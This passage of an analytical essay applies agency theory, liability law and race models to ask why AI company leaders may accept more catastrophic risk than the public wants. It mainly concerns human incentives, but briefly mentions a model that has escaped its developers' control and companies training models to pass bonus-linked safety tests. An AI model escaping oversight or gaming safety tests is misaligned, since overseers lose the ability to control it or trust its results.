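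How much a delay reduces the risk depends on how people learn about a technology. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), they learn partly by developing it and partly by letting time pass. If most of the learning comes from development, a pause does little to improve safety. The paper judges with hindsight that the pause proposed in a well-known 2023 open letter would have been premature, since people learned a great deal from continued scaling and it did no significant harm. But the paper also defends speed limits that adjust as evidence comes in, because they work whatever the company's preferences are. A regulator could therefore use them without finding out an executive's G.

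### Who pays when a launch goes wrong

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines agency costs as the total cost of having an agent make decisions for a principal. They are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behavior, and the value still lost because the agent doesn't choose exactly what the principal would.

Jensen and Meckling give the example of an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and wants to borrow $100 million. No sensible lender would agree, because the entrepreneur would have a strong reason to choose projects with a small chance of a large payoff. She would keep most of the gains if a project succeeded, and the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

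The long shot can attract the owner even when it is worth less overall. Suppose she has borrowed 100 and must choose between a project that is certain to pay 110 and one that pays 200 or nothing with equal chances. The safe project is worth more, since the gamble pays only 100 on average. But after repaying the loan, she would keep 10 from the safe project and an average of 50 from the gamble (100 half the time, nothing otherwise), so she chooses the gamble.

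An AI executive who pays for a huge training run with other people's money is in a similar position, especially if her own stake is small. However, lenders can anticipate the problem and charge more interest, write restrictions into the loan or insist on audited accounts. Jensen and Meckling showed that the owner ends up paying for these precautions through the terms she gets, so she has a reason to find cheap ways of proving to lenders that she'll act in their interests.

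Unlike a lender, the public can't charge a frontier company a higher rate for a riskier model or refuse to take part, so the executive has no such charge to reduce by being careful.

People harmed by a company can usually sue it afterwards, which gives it some reason to avoid harming them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than $30,000. The paper also considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility might build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and might then spend too little on making it safe.

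Limited liability caps L in the threshold formula. A company that could cause 100 of harm but has assets of only 10 behaves like the executive in the table who bears a tenth of the loss. Shavell (2005) later showed that people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might do engage in the dangerous activity too often, as well as too carelessly. In the 1986 model, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care increases with wealth. Other things being equal, this implies that Google DeepMind, whose parent has a great deal to lose in court, will be more cautious than a small start-up, unless the parent has arranged its subsidiaries so that victims can't reach its assets.

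Strict liability makes an injurer pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take the care the law required. Shavell found that negligence works better on injurers with limited assets, because taking enough care frees them from liability, which can be worth the effort even if they couldn't afford to pay for the whole loss. But a company that has taken due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no legal reason to do less of the risky activity. Negligence law could therefore lead a frontier company to test thoroughly before each release without slowing the pace of its releases.

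An insurer with money at risk would check how careful its customer was, but Shavell explained that the people who most need insurance don't buy it because much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. For someone with $30,000 who bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, that share would be 70%. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) therefore argued that governments should require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through a single specialized insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he states that it didn't fund the research.

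Such an insurer could make AI companies more careful about disasters that cost billions of dollars. It could do much less about the largest disasters, because nobody would be left to make a claim if everyone were killed and because, as Anthropic has warned investors, the losses might be more than insurers could cover.

### What owners can see and measure

Even when owners want caution, they may not be able to tell whether they are getting it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who sees results but not the work behind them. In one example, the agent repairs a machine, which is likely to run longer if he works more carefully. The owner knows how long the machine ran but not how careful the repairman was, and a carefully repaired machine can still break down early.

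If the owner could watch the work, she could demand the right amount of care and penalize anything less. Since she can't, she has to tie the repairman's pay to how long the machine runs. That makes him work harder, but it makes his income depend on luck, and she has to compensate him for a risk he dislikes. Holmstrom proved that any further information about the agent's actions, however imperfect, can make both of them better off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), in its account of his shared Nobel Prize, describes the same principle as a guide to how owners should link a chief executive's pay to relevant information.

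When disasters are rare, results are a particularly poor guide to how careful an executive is. Suppose a careful executive runs a 1% chance of disaster each year and a careless one runs a 2% chance. A board that can't tell which kind it has hired starts by giving each a 50% chance. After a year without a disaster, it should raise the chance that its executive is careful to only 50.3%. The board has learned almost nothing about safety in that year, but it has received twelve months of revenue figures.

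Holmstrom's result supports outside audits of AI safety, even mediocre ones, because they would give a board more evidence than the absence of disaster. But the result assumes that whoever receives the information wants to use it, and a board that cares only about growth could read an excellent audit and change nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered agents who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their main example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right. Rewarding the measured task draws agents' attention away from the others, and the harder those others are to measure,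 the weaker the reward should be. Sometimes the best contract is a flat salary, even when one task can be measured well.

A board can measure an AI company's revenue, number of users, benchmark scores and release dates much more easily than it can measure how far an executive has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. If the board pays her for growth, she has a reason to move her best engineers and computing power from safety to products, even if she means no harm. Paying her for passing safety tests might not fix this. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test. A company could do something subtler, such as training a model until it passes the particular tests that count toward the bonus.

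They also suggested remedies other than weaker incentives. Owners can forbid things when they can't measure performance well enough to reward it, as a safety framework does when it bars a release until certain tests are complete. Owners can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the others to someone on a more or less fixed wage. The committee at OpenAI that can hold back a release resembles such a split. But the split isn't real if the chief executive still sets the safety team's budget and deadlines, because the person with the strong incentives is then still in charge of the task that nobody can measure.

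Agents who own the asset they work with have a reason to look after it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom even considered owners who are too cautious with their assets. A founder who expects to hold her shares for decades would worry about an accident that ruined the company's reputation, but she would have less reason to worry about harm that nobody could trace to the company.

### Careers and the fear of losing office

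Executives also care about what other people will conclude from their decisions. Economists call this career concerns, and it can make people more cautious. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* recounts a 1999 example in which Holmström showed that a manager may turn down good investments to protect her reputation. The paper also considers a doctor who must choose between a drug with well-known effects and surgery whose outcome depends on her skill. If she prescribes the drug, nobody learns how good a surgeon she is, which a doctor with a fine reputation may prefer. But she may also operate when she shouldn't, because choosing surgery shows confidence in her ability.

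Which effect is stronger depends on how much a success or a failure would change the executive's career. She has reason to play safe if one failure would end her career and one more success would add little to it, and reason to gamble if a single spectacular success would make her reputation for life and people quickly forget failures. In AI, people seem likely to forget an ordinary failure, such as a disappointing model, but an accident that kills people seems more likely to end a career. Career concerns could therefore make the same executive bold about an expensive training run and careful about a release that might cause a scandal. They give her much less reason to be careful about internal use, where outsiders may never find out what went wrong.

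The threat of dismissal can also backfire. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models voters who must decide whether to keep a leader who has taken the country to war. The leader knows much more than they do, so they can't tell whether the war was sensible when it started and have to judge it by how it turned out. This discourages reckless wars, but it also means voters sometimes remove a good leader who was unlucky. And a leader who is losing may keep fighting a war that well-informed voters would end, because stopping means certain removal and only an unlikely victory could save the leader's job. Downs and Rocke called this gambling for resurrection.

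To fit this into the threshold formula, we have to drop the assumption that waiting costs nothing. If waiting costs a party W, its threshold rises to (G + W)/(G + L). Take the executive with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, and suppose her investors will replace her unless she launches soon, which she would mind as much as a loss of 20. Her threshold goes from 9.1% to 27%. (A rival that is about to launch can also make waiting costly, even for an executive whose job is safe.)

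If AI executives behave like the leaders in this model, those whose companies are falling behind or running out of money would take the most risk, and those comfortably ahead would take less. The effect would also depend on who can dismiss them. Musk and Zuckerberg have voting control, so they have less reason than Altman or Amodei to gamble to keep their jobs, but also less reason to fear being dismissed for recklessness.

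### Why pleasing shareholders can make the public worse off

Most research on executives treats shareholders as the principal and focuses on how to make managers serve them. When an executive is more cautious than the shareholders, making her serve them moves her further from the caution the public wants.

A launch could lead to a disaster that most people would survive, such as an AI-run cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. A citizen who depends on those hospitals gains 1 if the launch succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, so she would rather wait if the chance of disaster is above 1.0%. A salaried chief executive also loses 100 if it fails, because her job, savings and reputation all depend on one company, but she gains 5 if it succeeds, so her threshold is 4.8%. The shareholders gain 10 or lose 50, since they can't lose more than they invested, and their threshold is 16.7%.

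The shareholders think their executive is too timid, so they give her shares and protect her from blame until her gains and losses match theirs. Her threshold rises by about 12 percentage points to 16.7%, the same as theirs. By the usual standards, closing this gap improves the company's governance, but it also widens the gap between her and the citizen from about 4 points to about 16.

If the executive had started with a threshold of 30%, because she wanted a place in history or was gambling to keep her job, tying her to the shareholders would instead have brought her closer to the public. To judge whether stronger shareholder control would slow AI down, we would need to know whether executives are more or less cautious than shareholders, which depends on what the executives own and how their companies pay them.

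Shareholders are likely to want more risk than the public does when the company can avoid paying for the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. A cyberattack that used several companies' models could have all three features, and shareholders might then lose almost nothing.

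Shareholders' interests are arguably closer to the public's than this suggests, because many people invest through funds that own a small piece of almost every large company. If an AI company caused a disaster, these investors would also lose money on their shares in hospitals, banks, airlines and insurers. Suppose a launch would earn an AI company's owners 10, and a disaster would cost them 100 on their AI shares and 900 on their other investments. An investor who held only the AI company would accept a disaster risk of up to 9.1%, while one who held the whole market would stand to lose 1,000 and accept only 1.0%, the same as the citizen in the first example.

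This is a good reason to expect some large investors to favor caution, but they would have trouble getting companies to act on that preference. Directors have no duty to protect investors' stakes in other companies, as Laster held in the Meta case. Diversified investors could vote for more cautious directors, but the founders can outvote them at Meta and SpaceX, and the trustees choose most of the board at Anthropic.

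Even with full control, diversified investors would count only the harm that lowers the value of their shares. An AI model that put truck drivers out of work might raise profits across the market, which these investors would welcome. Job losses are among the public's main reasons for wanting AI to slow down, so diversification could move shareholders further from the public on this issue. Diversification does more to align shareholders with the public on disasters that would wreck the whole economy.

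### The objection that leaders would die too

A catastrophe that kills everyone would kill an AI executive and her family too. So it seems that she has as much reason as anyone to prevent one, and that nobody needs to worry about her incentives regarding extinction.

The objection is right about L. Limited liability does not cap an executive's losses if she dies. In the table, the executive who gains 10 and can lose only 10 accepts a risk of up to 50%. If she stands to lose 100 like everybody else, she accepts at most 9.1%, which removes most of the gap between her and the citizen.

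Sharing the danger doesn't close the whole gap, because her threshold is still about nine times the citizen's 1.0%. The remaining difference comes entirely from G, the gain each expects from the launch. If she expects to gain ten times as much as an ordinary person, it can be rational for her to accept a risk of death that the ordinary person would refuse. Test pilots, for example, have as much to lose in a crash as their passengers would, but they get more out of the flight. Sharing the danger also doesn't correct her beliefs. If she puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% when it is really 5%, she will go ahead believing the launch is much safer than it is, even though a disaster would kill her too.

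The disagreement arises because the people who decide on a launch expect more benefit from it, or less danger, than the people who don't. Even if an executive ignores the billions of other people who would die, that does not cause the disagreement. If a billion citizens each gain 1 and risk 100, their combined threshold is still 1.0%, as it is for each of them alone, because adding people multiplies the gains and losses equally.

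Some of the literature on AI risk assumes that a shared danger won't stop a race. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites historical parallels in which some people took more risk to get ahead, "even if everyone may lose in the end". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formally models two companies that may still race even though a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. The objection also applies only to disasters that the leaders couldn't escape. In a cyberattack or a wave of layoffs, an executive would lose much less than the people hit hardest, so the ceiling on L applies again.

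### When the most optimistic leader decides for everyone

Leaders can be less cautious than the public wants even if every one of them is unselfish and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people, any one of whom could take an action that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each will act if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Whether it happens therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more people there are, the further above the truth that estimate is likely to be.

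One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Suppose the action is harmful, with a value of −1. One person acting alone would wrongly judge it beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. If the leaders of the five main American frontier companies were all well-meaning and each was right 84% of the time, a harmful launch would still be more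 likely than not.

The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the winner may have paid too much by everyone else's estimate. Experienced bidders therefore bid less than they think the prize is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculated a similar correction for people who can act alone. In their example, a sole decision-maker would see any value above zero as worthwhile. When two people can act, each should do so only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and when four can, only if they estimate it at 1 or more. An AI leader who finds that only she thinks a launch is safe should treat this as evidence that she is wrong.

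The model probably overstates the problem for AI in one respect and understates it in another. It assumes that people make errors independently, but AI leaders read the same research and hire each other's staff. If their errors tend to coincide, having five leaders adds less danger than the model implies. But they may then all be too optimistic at once, which the model leaves out. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in AI because the industry is young and full of venture-backed start-ups. Also, most people who thought advanced AI was too dangerous to build didn't start companies to build it.

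The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who acts. Many AI leaders would dispute that, because they believe their own company would develop a powerful AI system more safely than a rival would. And after one company launches, the others still have to decide whether to launch, unlike the other landowners in Australia once the rabbits were loose. Each further launch can add to the danger.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgment suggests. They could share their evidence, correct their estimates or accept a group decision, such as a majority vote. In a precedent from biology, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines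 for resuming the work.

The main objection to this advice is that people who ignored their peers have done the world a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raised it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them would presumably have disapproved. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* reads their discussion as conceding that history doesn't support their principle. Their own answer to the objection was that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have held back too many good ideas in the past, so that a bias toward acting alone helped to balance it. That pressure looks weak in an industry where investors reward being first. Ellsberg's leak also couldn't have killed everyone if he had been wrong, and the case for tolerating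 people who act alone is strongest when others can survive and correct their mistakes.

A vote would also raise the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues described a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favor, but almost all of the millions affected are against. They thought it might be morally better to count everyone affected, but left the question open. They also noted that a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who chose not to develop the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of the frontier companies would have this bias. It would stop one unusually optimistic leader from deciding for the rest, but if most of the leaders had a threshold of 9% and the public had a threshold of 1%, the leaders could vote to go ahead at a risk of 5%.

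## Models of competition between AI companies

In the analysis so far, an executive who waits leaves the world unchanged. In a race, a rival may launch instead, exposing everyone to whatever risk the rival takes.

Suppose the rival's launch would end in disaster with probability r. The executive gains nothing if it goes well and loses L if it doesn't, so waiting costs her rL on average. Launching still brings her (1 − q)G − qL. She prefers to launch when:

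q < (G + rL)/(G + L)

The table applies this to the executive who gains 10 from a launch and to someone with the citizen's payoffs, who gains 1. Both lose 100 in a disaster.

| Decision-maker | Threshold with no rival | Rival's risk is 2% | Rival's risk is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen's payoffs (G = 1) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Executive (G = 10) | 9.1% | 10.9% | 16.4% |

If the rival's risk, r, is 8%, the executive and an ordinary citizen in her position would both launch a model with a 5% chance of disaster. So a leader who goes ahead at a risk the public rejects isn't necessarily greedy or vain, and taking away her shares might not change her decision. Her personal incentives do matter for more dangerous models. At a 12% risk, she would launch and the citizen would wait. The incentives of the rival's leader also matter, because r depends on how careful that leader is.

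An executive has to guess r, the rival's risk, and whether to hurry or wait can depend on that guess. If the rival's risk is actually 2%, the citizen would wait when the company's own risk is 5%. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to argue that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. He thinks it too cynical to attribute their rivalry to money. But if each leader estimates their own risk at 5% and everyone else's at 8%, they all have a reason to hurry, even though at most one of them can be right about being the safest.

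The formula also assumes that launching first stops the rival from launching. Suppose the rival launches a few months later regardless, and its model carries a separate 8% risk that would also wipe out the executive's gains. Her launch then adds a risk without removing the rival's, and the thresholds fall back to 9.1% and 1.0%. "They'll do it anyway" is a good reason to launch only if going first prevents the rival's launch or makes it safer. Frontier companies release new models every few months, and so far no release has kept the others from following. The argument is stronger for a company that expects its lead to become permanent or that can use the lead to get safety rules adopted.

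### How the number of companies affects the danger

In a race model, rivals weigh safety against speed because finishing first brings a greater reward. Much of the later work on AI starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

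A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the teams settle on a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or on complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. Adding teams reduces safety because each team wins less often, and so suffers less often from its own corner-cutting, while a little extra speed helps it as much as before. Halving the enmity, e, makes two teams perfectly safe but leaves five with a 60% chance of disaster.

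In this model, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. One example has two teams with e = 1 and μ = 3, so that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, they take no risks. If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 15%, because weak teams take more risks. If they also know each other's skill, the chance is 30%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

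This last version seems closest to the frontier companies, which watch each other closely. In September 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal AI model work on a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumors that Anthropic had already solved it, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. In the competition model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a smaller lead means less caution. Amodei, too, compared his six-week delay with the small gaps between companies.

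Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

These results depend on the competition being a single race. So far, competition between AI companies a few months apart has been more like a series of short races, in which the loser of one can win the next. A company that expects another chance has less reason to risk everything to win the current race. The model fits better if one race proves decisive, for instance because the first company to automate AI research gains a permanent lead.

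Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, based their model on resources instead of skill. Each firm splits a limited amount of money, staff and computing power between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes what they call doom. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does.

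They also found that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. In a news article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

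A simple example with invented numbers shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Five companies are equally likely to win a race with a 15% chance of disaster. The winner gains 10 if there is no disaster, and every company loses 100 if there is one. The winner's expected gain is 8.5 and its expected loss is 15, so even a company certain to win would lose 6.5 on average. But a company that drops out expects to lose 15, because the other four carry on. If it stays in and the risk is no higher, it also has a one-in-five chance of the 8.5, which reduces its expected loss to 13.3. All five would be better off if none of them raced.

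The example holds only if no single company makes much difference to the danger. If a company's departure would lower the risk from 15% to 13%, that company should leave. A small developer can argue more convincingly that it is only one of many than OpenAI or Anthropic can, since the departure of either would change the race for everybody.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model helps to explain why AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Common rules would relieve each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety. This explanation fits OpenAI's behavior in September 2026, when it was appealing for a slowdown while still competing, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Bores has accused the company of lobbying against mandatory audits, which would fit the explanation less well.

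In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to make doom less likely. Above it, extra resources make doom more likely. A government that restricted access to chips might therefore make a race among many companies safer and a race between two or three more dangerous. The government would find it hard to know which kind of race it faced, because that presumably depends on how much companies value AGI and how bad they think doom would be.

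Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found four kinds of policy that can help in some circumstances:

- **Consolidation:** Fewer firms means less pressure to put resources into speed. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.
- **Control of resources:** Restrictions help in some markets, and extra support helps in others.
- **Commitments:** If one company can convince the others that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.
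- **A cautious public competitor:** A government project that put safety first could make private companies more careful, even though it adds a runner to the race.

The threshold formula suggests why the public project might work. If the most likely winner after you is a careful government laboratory, r might be 2% instead of 8%, and someone with the citizen's payoffs would again choose to wait at a risk of 5%.

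It is harder to persuade people that AI companies should consolidate. Cowen would like all the companies, including Meta and Google, to end up roughly even in a competitive market. In most race models, a near tie among many companies is about the most dangerous arrangement possible. But these models barely cover what a single winner might do with its power, which is a good reason not to treat them as a case for monopoly.

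The number of teams in the race depends on their incentives as well as on government policy. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a contest in which only the strongest teams find it worthwhile to enter. If the model is right, a race as expensive as the one to build AGI will stay small even without policies that limit entry.

The results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues depend on the assumption that a company has a fixed pool of resources, so anything it devotes to safety leaves less for speed. That seems about right over a few months, since a company can't get many more chips in that time. But as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, companies also use computing power to serve customers, and they could use some of that for safety research instead. In Gan's simulations of a single company under a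 regulator, this cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14% without delaying any new capability. Cutting capability research as well lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

A company with rivals might lose the customers it served badly, so the option costs more when companies compete than it does in Gan's model. The option also wouldn't satisfy people who want AI to arrive more slowly because they worry about their jobs, since new models would be released on the same dates.

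### Whether a bigger disaster would slow the race

If the rival's AI model is as dangerous as the executive's own, r equals q, and the inequality holds for every q below 100%. She therefore launches however dangerous her AI model is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built an economic model of launch timing around this result. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, though many of the examples are companies. Economists use this type of model to study irreversible investments, and usually find that a larger possible loss makes waiting more attractive.

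In Tan's model, the side that launches first pays a cost I and gets AGI worth V with probability π. Otherwise there is a disaster, and both sides lose D. The side that comes second gets nothing if the launch succeeds. Because each side loses D in a disaster whether it comes first or second, D cancels out when it compares the two. Each side therefore wants to launch as soon as V rises above I/π, however large D is.

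Suppose a launch costs 9 and has a 90% chance of working, and a failure causes a disaster that costs each side 900. The two sides race to launch once AGI is worth 10. Counting the disaster, a launch is worthwhile for the side that makes it only once AGI is worth 110, and for both sides together only once it is worth 210. Tan calls the range from 10 to 110 the "suicide region" because each side launches there even though it expects to lose by it. If a disaster would cost each side 1,800 instead, the two sides still launch once AGI is worth 10, but the region extends to 210.

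Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, won't slow the race unless it leads to rules that change the payoffs. It could even speed up the race. A side that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With these numbers, an advantage of one percentage point in safety is worth 9, enough to cover the entire cost of launching. The advantage is worth more if the potential disaster is worse. In Tan's reading, Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their speed by claiming to be safer than their rivals.

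However, I/π can't be used to predict the effect of a small disaster. The loss cancels because both sides suffer it equally, which is true of extinction but not of most accidents. If a company's model shuts down a hospital, that company faces the lawsuits, angry customers and investigators, while its rival may gain some business, so the prospect of such a loss does deter it. Warning shots could plausibly make companies more careful about accidents they would be blamed for, without much changing their attitude to extinction.

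Tan's remedies either make the payoffs unequal in this way or make the prize less unequal. A regulator could require a company to put up a large deposit before launching and keep it if the company launched without an independent safety certificate. The company would lose the deposit even if nothing went wrong, because a penalty that applied only after an extinction could never be collected. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the disaster, which Tan admits is impossible, but a smaller deposit would still raise the launch point.

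The alternative is for the winner to share AGI's value with the loser. In the example, guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the value raises the launch point only from 10 to 20, and guaranteeing 40% raises it to 50. Raising it to 210 would take a share of about 48%. If the two sides split the value equally, coming first has no advantage and neither has a reason to hurry.

Monitoring would have limited benefits. Tan expects that both sides would relax if each could see that the other was years from launching. But a side that saw its rival about to launch might rush out an unsafe system of its own. For companies a few months apart, the relaxed period would be short.

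The result depends most on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, and there is more reason to doubt this of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models of similar quality, and none of them has been left with nothing after a few months in second place. As long as that continues, the pressure to be first is weaker than Tan's numbers imply. The numbers would be more realistic if company leaders believed that the next few months would settle the race permanently, and some of their statements about self-improving AI suggest that they might believe this.

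Tan also assumes that if one side holds back, the other launches. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND, which Tan discusses, the two sides decide before the race begins whether to cooperate, and a large enough disaster does make cooperation stable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two-company model mentioned earlier, each company can respond to the other by changing its speed at any time, anywhere from a complete stop to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has gone beyond what is safe.

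According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI companies can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Faster safety research doesn't necessarily end the race, even when it advances almost as quickly as AI. Companies that hide what they can do make it harder for everyone to hold back.

This model seems to describe AI companies better than Tan's does, because they see each other's releases every few months and can slow down or speed up in response. It is weaker on internal use, since a company could delay its releases while still racing internally without anyone else knowing.

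### When rivals have reasons to be careful

Competition sometimes makes companies safer, most obviously when customers can see the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency suffers. Each agency can train the chatbot further to make such accidents rarer.

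Fewer accidents mean lower costs, which let an agency win business from the others. Each therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the profits of the whole industry. In Tsoy's formulas, if doubling the safety data halves the accidents, five agencies with moderately similar services would each want about 50% more of that data than would be best for them jointly. (Adding still more agencies can reduce each one's investment, because it leaves them with less profit to protect.)

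The frontier company is the supplier in this model, and the results for suppliers are less encouraging. It may invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits every agency and the fees it negotiates capture only part of that benefit. Frontier companies also sell directly to the public, and in that business they have the same reasons as the agencies to avoid embarrassing mistakes.

Tsoy's result assumes that accidents hurt the company whose product caused them. This is reasonable for rude or misleading chatbots, whether or not one company is a few months ahead of another. Because the model leaves out catastrophic risks, it gives us reason to expect a competitive industry to make well-behaved products, but not to approach the next training run carefully.

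A company might also hold back to let a rival find out whether a new kind of model is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that each choose between launching now and testing privately first. Whoever launches first gets a larger share of the market, but everyone then learns whether that company's technology is safe. Because the two technologies are similar, the other company also learns a lot about its own.

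When the chance that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, the companies launch too early. When it is higher, they launch later than would be best for them jointly, because each hopes the other will go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. When it is higher still, neither launches at first, which is also what they would do if they coordinated. More danger therefore leads to more caution in this model, unlike in Tan's, because a company that waits can learn from the other's launch and avoid its own share of the liability.

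Companies are also more likely to rush to launch too early when their technologies are similar. If one company's model is safe, the other's probably is too, so a company that waits is more likely to face a successful rival with a head start. In some cases, each company launches early only because it expects the other to, and both would have waited if each had expected the other to wait.

A lag of a few months suits this model because it gives a company time to watch a rival's release and learn from it. But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which is realistic for a chatbot on the company's own servers but not for a model that thieves have copied or that has escaped its developers' control. A company also learns nothing from systems that a rival uses only internally.

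Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could be in a country's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. If a country that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing makes a country's own AI perfectly safe but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1, and both countries lose C in a catastrophe.

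Under the paper's formulas, two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest where a small lead matters a lot will race if C is below about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other doesn't. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. If the countries are less sure that a lead will bring victory, they have less reason to race, and the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

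The figure of 8.9 seems to contradict Tan's finding that no disaster is large enough to make a rival wait. The models differ in what happens to the side that waits. In Tan's model, it is certain to lose and faces the same danger as before. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an evenly matched country that pauses while the other races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore lowers the danger to everyone, including the country that pauses. Their "pause" looks more like slow and careful development than a moratorium, because the country that pauses can still win. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, self-interest would favor it much less.

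Even so, Roussel and colleagues found that the incentive to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, which is worrying for companies a few months apart. A bigger lead removes that incentive only for the leader. If C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides make the same choice, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, but the laggard always races because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

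The paper's players are also countries, which can expect to survive a few years in second place. A company that pauses alone may lose its investors before then, and its executive may lose her job, so C would have to be larger to deter her. A mutual pause would be easier on both companies if each could trust the other to keep to it.

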